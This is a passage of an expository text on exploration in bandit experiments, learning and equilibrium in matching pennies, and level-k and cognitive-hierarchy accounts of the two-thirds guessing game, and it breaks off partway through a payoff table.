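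Win-stay lose-shift fitted the most students at this stage, but they can't really have been using it. Even those whom it fitted best became less likely to switch as a problem went on, after wins and losses alike, and under this rule the chances stay fixed. The students were also more likely to choose a box if they had chosen it last time, even when its record was no better. Hudja and Woods therefore added inertia to two of the rules that compare boxes. With two boxes, the reinforcement version is

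chance of staying = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(V of current box − V of other box + k))),

where k, which is zero or more, measures the reluctance to switch. If λ is 5 and k is 0.2, a player who values the boxes equally stays 73% of the time. The other box has to look better by 0.2 before she is as likely to leave as to stay.

The second new rule replaces the running values with the correct expected rates:

chance of staying = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(m of current box − m of other box + k + w))),

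where w is an extra bonus for the current box that applies only after a win. Hudja and Woods call it biased myopic, because the player learns the odds correctly but plans only for the next draw.

One of these two rules fitted best for 164 of the 215 students. Hudja and Woods had designed the rules after seeing the data, which made the good fit less convincing, so they ran a new treatment with 59 other people. One of the two rules fitted best for 43 of them. In each experiment, slightly more than half of the people were closest to some form of reinforcement learning.

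Under either rule, people explore without meaning to. They sometimes choose the worse-looking box by chance, most often when the boxes look similar, or stay with a box out of inertia after it has started to look worse. Both would be mistakes for a perfect planner, but they can help players who never explore on purpose: when Hudja and Woods simulated the students' rules with less randomness or less inertia, average earnings fell.

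### Do people compare at all?

Both rules assume that people compare the machines. Biologists who study foraging usually assume, more simply, that an animal keeps feeding in one place until the results fall below some threshold and then moves on. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, tested the two ideas on a restless bandit.

In their first experiment, 258 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose 300 times between two decks of cards and earned two cents for every ace. The proportion of aces in each deck changed over time, and the players knew it would. They did fairly well, choosing the better deck 76.6% of the time. They stayed with a deck after 93.3% of wins but switched after only 39.2% of losses, so few of them can have followed a strict win-stay lose-shift rule.

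If people compare the two decks, they should be more likely to leave one when the other is good. Zid and colleagues checked this separately for each of the 254 people who switched at least once. For 118 of them, a better current deck clearly made staying more likely. A better alternative clearly made staying less likely for only 11, and three people showed both effects.

A player can't see how the other deck is changing, so it isn't surprising that its true odds had little effect. But the result was much the same using estimates that a Bayesian player could have formed from the cards she had seen. The timing of switches also suggested a threshold. Players who compare the decks should switch most when the two are about equally good, whether both are good or both are bad, but people switched less when the decks were generally good.

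The researchers then built a threshold model out of the reinforcement rule. It keeps a single value v, for the current deck, and updates it in the usual way. The formula for the choice is

chance of staying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v − ρ))),

where ρ is the threshold and β measures how sharply the difference matters. After a switch, v starts again at ρ. If ρ is 0.5, β is 5 and the learning rate is 0.4, a win on the new deck takes v to 0.7 and the player stays 73% of the time. A loss takes v to 0.3 and she stays only 27% of the time. This is close to satisficing, with ρ as the aspiration level, except that Simon's aspiration level moves with experience and ρ is fixed for each person.

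The threshold model predicted people's choices better than the ordinary reinforcement model, which compares decks. It could also account for four people who chose the same deck all 300 times, although the researchers had left them out when fitting it. In simulations, a group this size included at least four such people 11% of the time under the threshold model, while the chance was less than one in a million under the reinforcement model.

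When Zid and colleagues ran both models with their best settings, the one that compared decks earned more than the threshold model, so the task's rewards don't explain why people chose as they did. But players who behaved more like the threshold model earned about as much as the others. It's possible that few people can compare decks well enough to benefit.

Four more experiments gave similar results. In one, the two decks' chances of an ace always added up to 100%, so players could work out the value of the deck they weren't using. The threshold model still did better. In another, people had three decks, and when they left one, most showed no clear preference between the other two. Among those who did, more favoured the worse deck than the better one.

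These results don't rule out that people compare options. When the researchers added a flexible form of inertia to the comparing model, it fitted better than the simple threshold model. With a similar addition, the threshold model again fitted better, but the typical difference for one person was very small. The strongest finding shared by Hudja and Woods and by Zid and colleagues is that people stay with an option longer than simple comparison predicts.

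The two studies reached different conclusions about whether people also look at the alternatives, and differences between the tasks may partly explain this. Hudja and Woods's boxes never changed and the boxes' past results were on the screen, so comparing them took little effort. With the changing decks, a player had to remember old results that might no longer apply. But Hudja and Woods didn't test a threshold rule of this kind, so we can't say how well it would have described their students' choices.

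### How far from rational?

The rational model arguably gets a lot right. As each of Hudja and Woods's problems went on, students experimented less, switched less and found the best box more often, as an optimal player would. They also experimented and switched more with three boxes than with two, as the theory predicts, although the evidence for some of these comparisons was weaker.

These trends are evidence of sensible learning, but they don't show whether the students were planning ahead, as an optimal player would. As results accumulate, a good box and a bad one usually look more and more different, so someone who uses logit choice will pick the worse one less often even if she never thinks beyond the next draw.

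Earlier studies had found a similar mix of good learning and limited planning. According to Gans and colleagues, experiments by Abraham Horowitz in 1973 and by Robert Meyer and Yong Shi in 1995 found that people revised their beliefs roughly as Bayesians would but gave too little weight to later pulls. Gans and colleagues' own experiment, in which students made 347 choices between pairs of machines, was less favourable to the rational model. The Gittins index fitted worst of the rules tested, and some of the simplest rules fitted best, though no single rule was best for everyone.

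Zhang and Yu report a more favourable result in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, which reanalyses the choices of 451 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each person had played 20 problems, each with four machines and 15 pulls. The best-fitting model combines Bayesian learning with a belief that any machine's odds may be redrawn at any time. The estimated chance of this was 19% per pull, so people behaved as if a machine changed about once every five pulls. This belief was mistaken, because the odds were fixed during each problem and the players had been told so. But it would make sense in ordinary life, where old experience of a restaurant or supplier becomes less reliable.

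The planning part of the model is less demanding than backward induction. The player chooses as if the next pull were her last chance to learn anything. Each machine's score is

expected rate + (pulls left after this one) × (expected rise in the best available rate).

In the example with two pulls, trying the unknown machine is expected to raise the best available rate from 0.55 to about 0.608. Its score is 0.5 + 0.058, or 0.558, which beats the familiar machine's 0.55, so the player correctly explores. If ten pulls remained after this one, the unknown machine's score would be about 1.08. This rule accounts for the value of information without a table of thousands of records, and in simulations it agreed with the optimal policy on more than 90% of choices.

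Zhang and Yu concluded that people explore in roughly this way. But when they fitted the models to each person separately, a much cruder rule did nearly as well, which was to choose the machine with the best estimated rate most of the time and pick at random otherwise. Zhang and Yu didn't test rules with inertia, and Hudja and Woods didn't test the planning rule, so we can't tell from these studies which one's best-fitting rule would do better against the other's.

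Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, report that people tend to explore too little when one option is known and the other is unknown, and too much when several options are unknown. They suggest that people may undervalue exploring in both cases, but that something else, such as randomness, makes them explore more in the second.

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) found differences of this kind when they gave the same people three standard bandit tasks. On average, people sought out uncertain options in two tasks and avoided them in the third, where the payoffs of all four options changed constantly. When 175 people repeated the tasks six weeks later, how often each person switched was fairly stable, but the estimates of how much they sought out uncertain options were only modestly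 so. After simplifying the models, the researchers could measure more general tendencies to explore, which were closely related to working memory. This suggests that some of what looks like a taste for exploring may be a difference in how much people can keep in mind.

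## Matching pennies: can rational players reason or compute their way to equilibrium?

An opponent who wants to win will try to work out a player's plans, whereas a slot machine's payout rate doesn't depend on them. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails without seeing the other's. Ann wins $1 from Ben if the pennies match, and Ben wins $1 from Ann if they don't.

In every outcome, the loser would have done better by turning their penny over, so any equilibrium must involve mixed strategies. If Ben plays heads with probability q, Ann expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal only when q is 1/2, and the same calculation for Ben gives 1/2 for Ann. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose heads half the time. Unlike in the stag hunt, players have no doubt about which equilibrium to play, so this game is a good test of whether ideal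 players would reach one at all.

### What the players must know

In any game, if all the players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. But in matching pennies, Ann and Ben can't both know which side the other will choose, because one of them would then want to switch. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, therefore treat a player's mixed strategy as the other player's uncertainty about what they will do. Ben picks a definite side, and "heads with probability 1/2" is what Ann believes about his choice.

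For two players, they proved that these beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other believes. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will play heads with probability 60%. Her best response is heads. Ben knows her belief, her payoffs and that she is rational, so he is sure she will play heads, and he plays tails. Ann can work this out too, so she must be sure he will play tails, which contradicts her belief that heads is 60% likely. Every belief except 50% leads to a similar contradiction.

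With two players, a single level of knowledge is enough for equilibrium. Many economists had supposed that equilibrium requires common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Three players can all be rational, know one another's beliefs and agree about the odds for each player separately, without being in equilibrium. In a version of one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Carla can take a safe $2 or bet that the other two players' pennies will match, which pays $3 if they do and nothing if they don't. In equilibrium the pennies match half the time, so the bet is worth $1.50 and she should refuse it. But if she thinks each of the other two is equally likely to choose either side, yet expects their choices to match three times in four, the bet is worth $2.25 to her and she takes it. To exclude such cases, Aumann and Brandenburger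 assume that the players' beliefs are common knowledge and would differ only if the players had different information.

The theorem shows what Ann and Ben's beliefs must be once each knows the other's, but it doesn't explain how they come to know them. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. They put little weight on this example, and they say that their framework describes what players do and believe, not why.

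### Learning from repeated play

Playing every day might give them the knowledge they need. A strategy is now a plan for what to do after every possible history of the game. Ann starts with beliefs about which plan Ben is following and revises them by Bayesian updating.

Suppose she thinks that Ben either always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses his coin every day, and considers these three plans equally likely. If he always plays heads, her estimate of the chance that he will do so tomorrow rises from 50% to 83% after one day and to more than 98% after five. If he tosses his coin, she will soon see both sides, which rules out the other two plans.

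Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a very general version of this. Each player need only give some positive probability, however small, to the plan the other is really following, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. The players' forecasts then become nearly correct, and because they choose best responses to these forecasts, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each player to toss a coin every day.

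The theorem doesn't require players to know each other's payoffs or start with similar beliefs, and it allows them to care about the future. But it describes only the long run, and Sobel (2000) warns in *Economists' Models of Learning* that play may be far from equilibrium for a long time before then.

### The plan nobody expected

A more serious problem is that rational players' beliefs may lack a "grain of truth", meaning that each player rules out the plan the other actually chooses. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this happens in many games when players' beliefs are reasonably broad.

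Nachbar shows what goes wrong by supposing that Ben has the same beliefs about Ann as she has about him. After the first day, each thinks the other will probably repeat what they did, so Ann's best response is to copy what Ben did, and Ben's is to play the opposite of what Ann did. If both play heads on the first day, then on the second Ann plays heads and Ben plays tails.

Ann has now seen Ben play both sides, so she concludes that he is tossing a coin. Every choice is equally good against a coin-tosser, so she may as well stay with heads. Ben has seen two heads, is more confident that she always plays heads, and stays with tails. Ann can go on losing like this every day without suspecting anything, because she gave no probability to a plan of playing heads once and tails ever after. She has still updated her beliefs correctly and chosen a best response to them.

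Allowing for more plans doesn't solve the problem. For any plan of Ann's that doesn't involve chance, Ben has one that beats it every day by working out her next move and doing the opposite. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls this her plan's evil twin. Suppose Ann's beliefs include the twin and she can learn to predict any plan they include. Facing the twin, she would eventually foresee her losses and do something else. Her original plan would have kept losing, so it can't have been a best response to her beliefs.

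The same is true of every plan in a broad enough set, such as all those that depend only on the last ten days or all those a computer program could carry out. Ann's best response to such a set is always too complicated to belong to it. Randomising doesn't help her, because a random plan can be a best response only if the definite plans it mixes are best responses too.

She also cannot treat every plan as possible, because no forecasting method can learn to predict them all. Whatever method she uses, Ben could plan to play tails whenever it puts the chance of heads above 50%, and heads otherwise. Her forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points every day.

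The result depends on what counts as reasonably broad. Nachbar requires, among other things, that the set of plans treat the two players and the two sides of the coin alike, and that it include trivial variations on any plan it contains. A set whose only plan is to toss a coin every day meets the grain-of-truth condition if both players toss coins, but then they believed in the equilibrium before they started. For Ann to be content with tossing a coin every day, she must give zero probability, not just a low one, to her opponent playing "always heads" or "always tails". Nachbar later extended the result to players who randomise and only approximately maximise their payoffs.

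Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to predict only the plans a rational opponent might follow, not every plan. Suppose two friends want to meet and each has to choose between two cafés. A friend who followed the evil twin's plan would always go to the wrong café and miss the meeting she wanted. No rational friend would do this, so the other doesn't need to be able to predict it. Norman shows that in many coordination games of this sort, players with broad beliefs can learn to predict each other while playing best responses.

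This is a good reply for those games, although it shows only that learning can succeed. The friends could still miss each other every day if they used the three simple plans from before. The reply fails in matching pennies because the evil twin is making money.

### Ice cream and potato chips

Nachbar's argument depends on which beliefs are reasonable. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, avoid that question by letting the players hold any beliefs and learn from what they see in any way. But they make the payoffs private. Suppose that if both pennies show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann plays heads and Ben plays tails, she buys him a Coke, and if she plays tails and he plays heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes these things.

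Suppose first that the players care only about today. If Ann expects Ben to play tails, she will certainly play tails. If Ben predicts well, he expects this and plays heads, so Ann's prediction was wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them must randomise.

But a rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. Suppose a Coke is worth $1.20 to Ben, chips are worth $1, and buying either prize for Ann costs him $1. He is indifferent only if he thinks Ann will play heads with probability exactly 10/21. His forecast depends on what has happened so far, and after ten days there are only about a million possible histories, so he has at most about a million possible forecasts. His tastes, however, could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they make him exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true on any other day, so every day at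 least one player predicts badly.

The proof is harder when players also care about the future, since they might follow elaborate plans that are predictable without being random. Foster and Young show that such plans don't help if the prizes differ only slightly in value. One player's gain is roughly the other's loss, so two good forecasters can't both expect to win much. If either heavily favoured heads or tails, the other would foresee an easy win. Both would therefore have to randomise for many days in a row, and almost no combination of tastes would keep them indifferent between heads and tails for that long. Almost certainly, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and their play never settles close to equilibrium.

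Harsanyi's doubts about mixed equilibria apply fully to Foster and Young's game, because rational players in it almost never choose at random.

Suppose both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, a learning rule under which each player chooses the best response to how often the other has chosen heads in the past. In the long run, each player chooses heads half the time, as in equilibrium. An outside observer might therefore not notice that in almost every round, the record of past play completely determines each player's choice, while the other player treats that choice as random.

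The proof also requires players to optimise exactly. A player who makes logit choices will randomise whenever two payoffs are close, so small mistakes may make learning easier. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* uses this idea in a rule where players test hypotheses about each other and replace those that fail.

### Can a computer find the equilibrium?

Perhaps the players could skip learning and calculate an equilibrium from the payoffs. In matching pennies this takes two lines of algebra. Fast methods also exist for every two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table.

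Other two-player games are harder to solve. If we knew which actions each player uses with positive probability, we could find those probabilities by solving linear equations. But the number of combinations to check grows quickly, from nine when each player has two actions to about a trillion when each has twenty. Cleverer methods don't check them all, but no known method is fast for every game.

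In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to games with only two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains why by describing a huge number of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. If we know a point where a path starts, the path must also end somewhere, and that end is a solution. But following the arrows one at a time may take an enormous number of steps.

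"Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class, so a fast way to find equilibria would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) lists among these finding prices that clear a market and dividing a cake so that nobody envies anyone else's share. The proof shows how to turn any problem in the class into a game whose equilibria all encode a solution to it. Most computer scientists think that no fast general method exists for such problems, although the theorem doesn't prove this.

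The better-known label, NP-complete, doesn't fit the problem of finding an equilibrium, because it applies to yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. Finding the equilibrium that pays the players most is NP-hard, so selecting an equilibrium by calculating the best one is probably even harder than finding just any equilibrium.

Finding an approximate equilibrium isn't much easier. The problem is still PPAD-complete if the permitted error shrinks in inverse proportion to some power of the game's size. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts Aviad Rubinstein's later proof, under a stronger assumption, that no fast method exists even if the permitted error is a small constant.

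These results are all about the worst case, so they don't show that the games people actually play are hard to solve. Many of those games are small, and others have a helpful structure. For example, in a simple model of traffic, commuters who keep switching to less congested routes eventually reach an equilibrium. But Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that adding small random amounts to the payoffs of the hardest games doesn't make them fast to solve, even on average, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised method.

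*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that economists who care that every game has an equilibrium should also care that equilibria are hard to find. That seems right for anyone who expects equilibrium in all games, however large, but it is a weak objection to using equilibrium to predict play in a game with two or three actions.

Even in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, limited computing power can change who wins. *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, gives an example in which one player names a large number and the other wins by finding its prime factors. With unlimited computing power, the second player always wins. In practice the first player nearly always wins, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor very large numbers. The fast methods for solving zero-sum games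 don't help, because they start from the full payoff table, which here has a row for every number the first player could name.

### A cheap rule with an easier target

Most learning rules avoid heavy computation and use only a player's own payoffs and past play. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a rule uncoupled if it ignores the other players' payoffs. In 2003 they proved that no uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game if players adjust their mixed strategies smoothly and deterministically in response to everyone's current strategies.

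In Foster and Young's game, for example, Ben's tastes for Coke and chips set Ann's equilibrium probability of playing heads at 10/21. She can't work this out from her own tastes, so she has to learn it from his behaviour. Some uncoupled rules do lead to equilibrium in a game this small, but none does so in every game.

Letting the rule use everybody's payoffs doesn't remove the problem. In 2023, Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved that in some games, no rule that continuously turns the players' current mixed strategies into their next ones leads to Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Their main proof uses unusual games, in which small changes to the payoffs can completely change the set of equilibria. But they also proved that in a less exceptional set of games, no such rule leads even to approximate equilibrium from every starting point, if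 the approximation has to be close enough.

Simple rules do much better at reaching an easier target, correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974. A mediator picks a combination of actions at random, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own part. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying alone, given what they can infer from their own instruction about everyone else's. If the two friends prefer different cafés but above all want to meet, the mediator could toss a coin to choose a café and send both there. Neither would gain by going to the other café alone.

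Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's action independently. Matching pennies has no other correlated equilibria. If the mediator tells Ann to play heads, she will obey only if Ben is at least as likely to be playing heads as tails, so "both heads" must be at least as likely as "Ann heads, Ben tails". Ben will obey an instruction to play tails only if "Ann heads, Ben tails" is at least as likely as "both tails". Likewise, "both tails" must be at least as likely as "Ann tails, Ben heads", which must be at least as likely as "both heads". Because this chain of inequalities ends where it began, all four combinations must be equally likely, each with probability 1/4.

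In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that a rule called regret matching leads average play to correlated equilibrium. Suppose Ann played heads on six of the last ten days, including today, and on those six days Ben played heads twice and tails four times. She lost $2 overall on those days, and would have won $2 by playing tails. Her regret is the difference of $4 divided by ten days, or 40 cents a day. The chance that she switches to tails tomorrow is proportional to this regret. If the chance is a quarter of the regret in dollars, it is 10%. If she has no regret, she plays heads again.

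When all players follow this rule, the long-run frequencies of the combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria in every game. Ann doesn't need to know Ben's payoffs or form beliefs about his plans. In matching pennies, each combination comes up a quarter of the time in the long run.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues describe related rules based on regret over a player's whole history, which also bring average play to equilibrium in games like matching pennies. Some use only the player's own winnings, as in a bandit problem, so Ann wouldn't have to see Ben's coin.

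This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the rule's guarantee applies only to averages over long periods, and play can keep cycling. The rule also does little to solve equilibrium selection. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both correlated equilibria, and so is any lottery between them.

### Do these failures matter for ideal players?

In the discussion that follows *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, a reader asks whether results about learning bear on rationality itself, or only on how limited agents behave. According to the reply, the failures of limited agents are no argument against the view that highly rational agents do, or should, reach equilibrium, and settling that question requires studying highly rational agents directly. It cites Aumann and Brandenburger, and Kalai and Lehrer, as having done so and found equilibrium under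 generous conditions.

This is a fair answer to the results on computation and on uncoupled rules. An ideal player could solve a PPAD-complete problem instantly, and wouldn't have to ignore the other player's payoffs if she knew them. But Nachbar's players and Foster and Young's already update correctly, choose exact best responses and have unlimited computing power, and they can still fail to reach equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's condition also seems too strict to call "generous", since, as Nachbar points out, players with broad beliefs will often violate it.

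Ken Binmore warned in 1987 that the idea of perfect rationality might contain a contradiction. Suppose each player chooses by a procedure that can analyze the other's procedure and predict its choice. If perfect rationality means responding as well as possible to any opponent, Ann's procedure must always match Ben's choice and Ben's must always avoid matching hers, which is impossible however powerful the procedures are.

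Nash's argument about a unique rational prediction doesn't show that Foster and Young's players would reach equilibrium, even though ordinary matching pennies has only one. The players don't know each other's payoffs, so they couldn't deduce it. The argument also gives Ann no reason to toss her coin, since if Ben is tossing his, anything she does is equally good.

A better reason for Ann to toss her coin is that it gives her an even chance against any opponent. But this is a reason to play safe, and the safe strategy can differ from the equilibrium one. Suppose that in the game with prizes the ice cream is worth $1.50 to Ann, the milkshake is worth $1, and buying either prize for Ben costs her $1. If she plays heads with probability 4/9, she can expect 11 cents a day whatever Ben does, and she can work this out from her own tastes alone. In equilibrium she would play heads with probability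 10/21, which she could calculate only if she knew Ben's tastes. She would still expect 11 cents a day, but only if Ben played his equilibrium strategy too.

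## Guessing two-thirds of the average: how people play a game for the first time

In the guessing game, each member of a group secretly names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. In the only equilibrium, everyone names 0. Players can find this number by reasoning alone, whereas equilibrium in matching pennies requires them to randomise. Even so, someone who names 0 when a group plays for the first time will almost certainly lose.

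Economists often call this game a beauty contest. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest. To win, a reader had to think about other people's opinions of other people's opinions.

### Down to zero

The average can't be more than 100, so the target, two-thirds of the average, can't be more than 66.7. A guess above 66.7 never does better than a guess of exactly 66.7, and sometimes does worse, so game theorists call it dominated. A rational player rules out these guesses. If she thinks the others are rational too, she expects nobody to guess above 66.7, so the target is at most 44.4. If she also thinks the others believe one another to be rational, the limit falls to 29.6. Each further step cuts the limit by a third. After twelve steps it is below 1, and 0 is the only guess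 that is never ruled out.

Each step needs another assumption about what other people believe. Rationality alone rules out only guesses above 66.7. A player who expects the others to average about 36 should guess about 24, and she is no less rational than someone who guesses 0. Hurwicz's warning about playing one's part in an equilibrium when others may not play theirs also applies here.

### Four rounds in a classroom

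Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds each. After each round she wrote all the guesses, their average and the target on a blackboard, and the winner earned 20 German marks, or about $13. Four groups, with 67 people in all, aimed for two-thirds of the average. Their average guesses were:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
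| A | 39.7 | 28.6 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| B | 37.7 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| C | 32.9 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| D | 36.4 | 26.5 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

Nobody named 0 in the first round. The best guess would have been about 25, so a player who named 0 would have lost to anyone with a number between 1 and 48. About one person in ten made a dominated guess. All four groups then moved towards the equilibrium of 0, but even in the last round only one person guessed below 1.

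### Counting steps

Nagel explained the first guesses with a model now known as level-k reasoning. Level-0 players pick a number without thinking about the others, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

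Nagel found that about half the first-round guesses were near 33 or 22, more than chance would explain, and that few were in between. Few people went beyond level 2, which also came closest to winning.

People who eliminated dominated guesses step by step would have started from 100, not 50, and stopped at 67, 44 or 30. Nagel's data didn't fit that pattern. She also had three groups aim for four-thirds of the average, a version in which no guess is dominated, so elimination can't begin. The median first guess in that version was 66, close to the level-1 guess of 67. People seem to have been responding to what they thought others would do rather than eliminating dominated guesses.

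To test whether guesses fall because people reason more deeply with practice, Nagel counted steps of reasoning from the previous round's average instead of from 50. In the two-thirds groups, two steps remained the most common depth throughout, so guesses fell largely because people applied the same reasoning to a lower starting point. But the share who took three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth, which suggests that some people learned to think a little further ahead.

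Nagel preferred a simpler account, in which people correct their last mistake. Suppose a player guesses 30 in the first round and the average is 36, so the target is 24. She guessed 60% of the starting point of 50, when 48% would have been right. Next time she should guess less than 60% of the new starting point, 36, or less than 21.6. About 73% of the time, players who hadn't won moved in the direction this rule predicts.

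### A mixture of thinkers

Level-k players have odd beliefs. A level-4 player expects a room full of level-3 players, although there are hardly any. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that someone who thinks k steps ahead knows the relative numbers of people at every lower step. She still overlooks anyone who thinks as far ahead as she does, or further. The share of people at each step follows a Poisson distribution,

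share at step k = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. Each additional step is harder, so the share at step k is τ/k times the share at the step below.

Camerer and colleagues suggest a τ of about 1.5 for predicting play in new games. With that value, a step-2 player thinks 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1. She expects them to average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. The other guesses follow in the same way.

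| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | about 34 | about 23 |

Weighting the guesses by these shares gives a predicted average of 33.5. Nagel's four groups averaged about 37, so this prediction is fairly close, and far closer than the equilibrium prediction of 0.

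The model matches Nagel's average when τ is 1.1. The matching τ is about the same for a group of 80-year-olds and a group of chief executives, but it is 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology and 3.7 for game theorists. Since a suitable τ can produce almost any average below 50, matching the average is a weak test. The spread of the guesses is a better test, because Camerer and colleagues didn't use it to choose τ. For Nagel's players, the model predicts a standard deviation of 19.4, and the actual one was 20.0. The model did worse on the most common guess, predicting 34 when it was actually 25.

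The model can also explain why people sometimes come close to equilibrium on their first attempt. Suppose a market has room for 30% of the firms that might enter. Entering pays 1 if no more than 30% enter and 0 otherwise, while staying out always pays 0.5. In equilibrium, about 30% enter. Step-0 players toss a coin. Step-1 players expect half the firms to enter, so they stay out. With τ at 1.5, step-2 players expect only 20% to enter, so they enter. Players at higher steps expect more than 30% to enter, so they stay out. Altogether, about 36% enter.

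In experiments, the number of entrants closely follows the size of the market, with slightly too many when the market is small. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1988 that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." Players in this game do better by doing the opposite of what most others do, so people who think further ahead offset the mistakes of those who don't. In the guessing game, by contrast, players do better by staying fairly close to the others, so one person's high guess gives everyone else a reason to guess higher.

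### Can't think further, or doesn't expect others to?

A player who guesses 33 may be unable to think another step ahead, or she may see where the argument leads but doubt that the others do. To separate these explanations, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, varied the opponents. They had 275 students at New York University play once in groups of eight for a $10 prize. Some played against classmates, some against seven economics graduate students trained in such games, and some against seven computers that picked numbers at random.

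Students playing against the computers don't need to work out how anyone else thinks. The best guess is 31.8, slightly below 33.3 because a player's own number counts towards the average. Anyone who can reason at least one step ahead should guess about this number. Of the students who played against computers, 49% guessed between 30 and 37, compared with 25% of those who played against classmates.

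The students' guesses averaged 28.6 against the graduate students and 35.1 against classmates. One in ten guessed below 1 against the graduate students, which nobody did against classmates. Some students could therefore reason further than their guesses against classmates suggested.

A high guess can have either cause. Roughly half the students seem to have had trouble with even one step of reasoning, since they missed the right answer when they knew exactly how their opponents would choose. Many of the others adjusted their guesses to their opponents. Another 54 students each made guesses for eight different mixtures of computers and graduate students. Their average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers, though slightly more than half of them seemed to guess at random.

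The levels describe people's guesses only roughly. Even with a fairly generous margin around each level's number, about 40% of the guesses against classmates didn't fit any level. The proportion was much the same in Nagel's two-thirds groups.

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, treat the number of steps of reasoning as something players in effect choose. Players behave as if they weigh the effort of another step, which depends on how good they are at this kind of reasoning, against its benefit, which depends on the payoffs. Their choice in the game also depends on how far they think their opponent can reason. The "as if" matters because someone who really calculated whether to think further would face the same regress as the house seller.

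If this is right, people should think further when more money is at stake. Camerer and colleagues found some evidence of this in a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72. The estimated number of thinking steps was about twice as high at stakes of $4 per person as at $1, but only 14 people played for the higher stakes.

### Does a person have a level?

If levels measured a lasting ability, someone who reasoned further than others in one game should also do so in the next. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) estimated people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between them. Knowing that Ann had a higher level than Bob in one family didn't help predict which of them would have the higher level in the other. Tests of strategic reasoning didn't generally predict people's levels either.

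People's levels were fairly consistent within one of the two families of games but not within the other. Some earlier experiments had found fairly stable levels, but they mostly compared one payoff-table game with another. Level-k models may still describe the spread of guesses in a group, as the cognitive hierarchy model does quite well. But a person's level seems to depend on the kind of game, so we can't assume that it will carry over to a different kind.

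### Habits from earlier games

People may carry over something else, such as a rule of thumb that has worked before. Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023), in *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, tested this with 600 people on Mechanical Turk. Each played 50 different games, with a new random partner each time, and saw the result after each one. For half of the people, outcomes that were good for one player were usually good for both. For the other half, what was good for one was usually bad for the other. Four games in the last twenty were the same for everyone. One of them was this:

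| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Play B** | 6, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
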